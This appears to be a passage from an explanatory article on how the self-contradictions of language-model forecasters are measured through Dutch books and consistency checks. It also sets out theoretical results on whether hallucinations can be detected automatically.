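The model's pair of forecasts scores worse than forecasts of 50% and 50% whatever happens, so we know before the year is over that the pair is faulty, but not which of the two forecasts is further from the truth. A pair can also pass the check and still be inaccurate. The pair in the last row is perfectly consistent, but it has by far the worst score if the bridge stays closed.

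The same fault shows up in betting. Suppose the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if an outcome happens, at a price equal to the probability it gave that outcome. We could sell it tickets on both outcomes for 60p each, collecting £1.20 and paying out exactly £1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no assignment of probabilities is consistent with the forecasts.

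Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies even in chess programs that play far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating the board makes no difference to the game. They gave 200,000 such positions to the program Leela Chess Zero, which rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). For 0.6% of them, its ratings of different orientations differed by more than 0.25. In another position, from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero. An amateur who doesn't know the best move can still see that one of these ratings must be wrong.

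Such failures are rare in chess but much more common when language models make forecasts. In the same 2023 experiments, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 was off by that much in 52.6% of cases. Rewording a question also changed the answers, and random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large differences.

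### Forecasters that contradict themselves

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules of probability. One is that the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. They tested o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The model failed more than half the time on the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

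More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, but the strength of the correlation depended on the rule. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between accuracy and consistency with the rule for two events was 0.92. On questions based on news articles, models that followed the rule for opposites more closely were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair forecasts by asking related questions and replacing the answers with the nearest consistent set. This made the forecasts more consistent with the rule used for the repair, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. They point out that a forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large failures on opposites fell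 from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Newer models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's returns on 98 stocks, putting each question in a separate session. They divided the possible returns into ranges, so they knew how the answers should fit together. One model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to the return being in one range or the other, although the two parts add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bet on each part and against the combination at these odds, with each winning bet paying a third of a pound, would make about 1.1p whatever happened.

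The largest profit that such bets can guarantee per pound staked equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the forecast that has to move most. This adjustment averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and about 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent. Accuracy varied much less between the models. Adding details unrelated to stock returns to the question could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

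People make related mistakes. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarises experiments in which people's probability estimates for an event and its opposite added up to about 100%, but their estimates for three or more alternatives added up to more than 100%, even though exactly one had to happen. A GPT-5.1 forecaster that Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* also did worse on larger sets of alternatives. Its average squared error was 0.047 for opposites, equivalent to a total of about 122% or 78%, and 0.224 for larger sets, equivalent to a total of about 147% or 53%.

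Yuan and colleagues found a way to improve consistency and accuracy together. They trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts for a group of related questions, using the reasoning behind each forecast. They tested it on 1,587 questions that became public after both models were trained. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by between 82% and 90%. When the smaller model received the forecasts without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

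By contrast, when the researchers gave the same job to a language model without special training, it removed every inconsistency they measured but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. The bridge example shows how this can happen. Changing both forecasts from 60% to 50% improves their total score, but if the bridge opens, the forecast that it would open gets worse. Two conflicting answers show that something is wrong, but deciding how to fix it requires information about the world.

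### Learning to recognise false statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that it is impossible in general to build a hallucination detector by training it only on true statements, even with unlimited data and computing power. A "hallucination" is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

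In their theorem, K is a fixed set of true statements. The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidates for K and can test whether a statement belongs to any given candidate. It receives the members of K one at a time, in any order and with repetitions allowed. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each member, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on, even if it never determines when that point has come.

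Suppose someone has started a machine in a locked room, and a language model asserts, for every positive whole number n, that the machine runs for at least n minutes. If the machine stops after 40 minutes, the first 40 statements are true and the rest are false. If the machine never stops, they are all true. We can defeat any detector of false statements as follows.

1. We show it statement 1 again and again. As far as it can tell, the machine may stop after one minute, in which case the model is wrong. A successful detector must therefore eventually guess that the model produces false statements.
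2. Once it does, we show it statement 2 again and again, until it makes the same guess.
3. We continue with statement 3, then statement 4, and so on forever.

Every statement eventually appears, so the machine never stops and the model was right about everything. But the detector has incorrectly flagged the model as wrong infinitely many times. If the detector ever stopped flagging it, we would keep repeating the current statement, and it would be wrong if the machine stops.

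Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out K from the same examples. E. Mark Gold studied this learning problem in 1967, as the problem of identifying a language from correct sentences alone. If a learner can identify K, a detector can use the learner's guess to check more and more of the model's statements. Conversely, we can use a detector to find K. We first discard any candidate that lacks an example we have seen. Some of the remaining candidates may contain all of K plus some false statements. To rule these out, we give the detector each candidate as if it were a language model's output, and the detector eventually reports that it contains something false. The first candidate to survive both tests is K.

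The paper illustrates the theorem by wrongly stating that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If K is the multiples of 6, for example, 6 eventually appears and no smaller number ever does. A learner can therefore identify K by guessing the multiples of the smallest number seen so far, so a detector does exist. The proof of the theorem doesn't rely on this example. The theorem also doesn't rule out detection when there are only finitely many candidates, because a learner can then always identify K.

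Labelled errors remove the difficulty if the detector eventually receives every possible statement, correctly labelled "true" or "false". The detector classifies the model as reliable until it receives a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce. In the example, if the machine stops after 40 minutes, the detector will eventually receive the statement "the machine runs for at least 41 minutes" with the label "false", and the model produces that statement. If the model never produces anything false, the detector never classifies it as unreliable.

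If this detector reports that the model makes false statements, the report is conclusive, but its guess that the model is reliable is always provisional. A search for a contradiction in a formal theory has the same asymmetry. The theorem also assumes that someone labels every false statement correctly. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a useful detector would need. They see the result as support for training methods in which people mark a model's mistakes. DeepSeek first trained its verifier on examples of this kind, using both flawed and correct proofs that mathematicians had scored.

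A checker can still test whether an answer follows from evidence that people have supplied, without learning which statements are true. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) distinguishes this kind of support from truth. In its example, a model knows that two countries held trade talks but not how the talks ended, and it claims that they agreed to cut tariffs by 15%. A checker with the same information can flag the claim as unsupported, although it might be true. If someone supplies a news report that mentions the 15% cut, the claim passes the check, even if the report is wrong.
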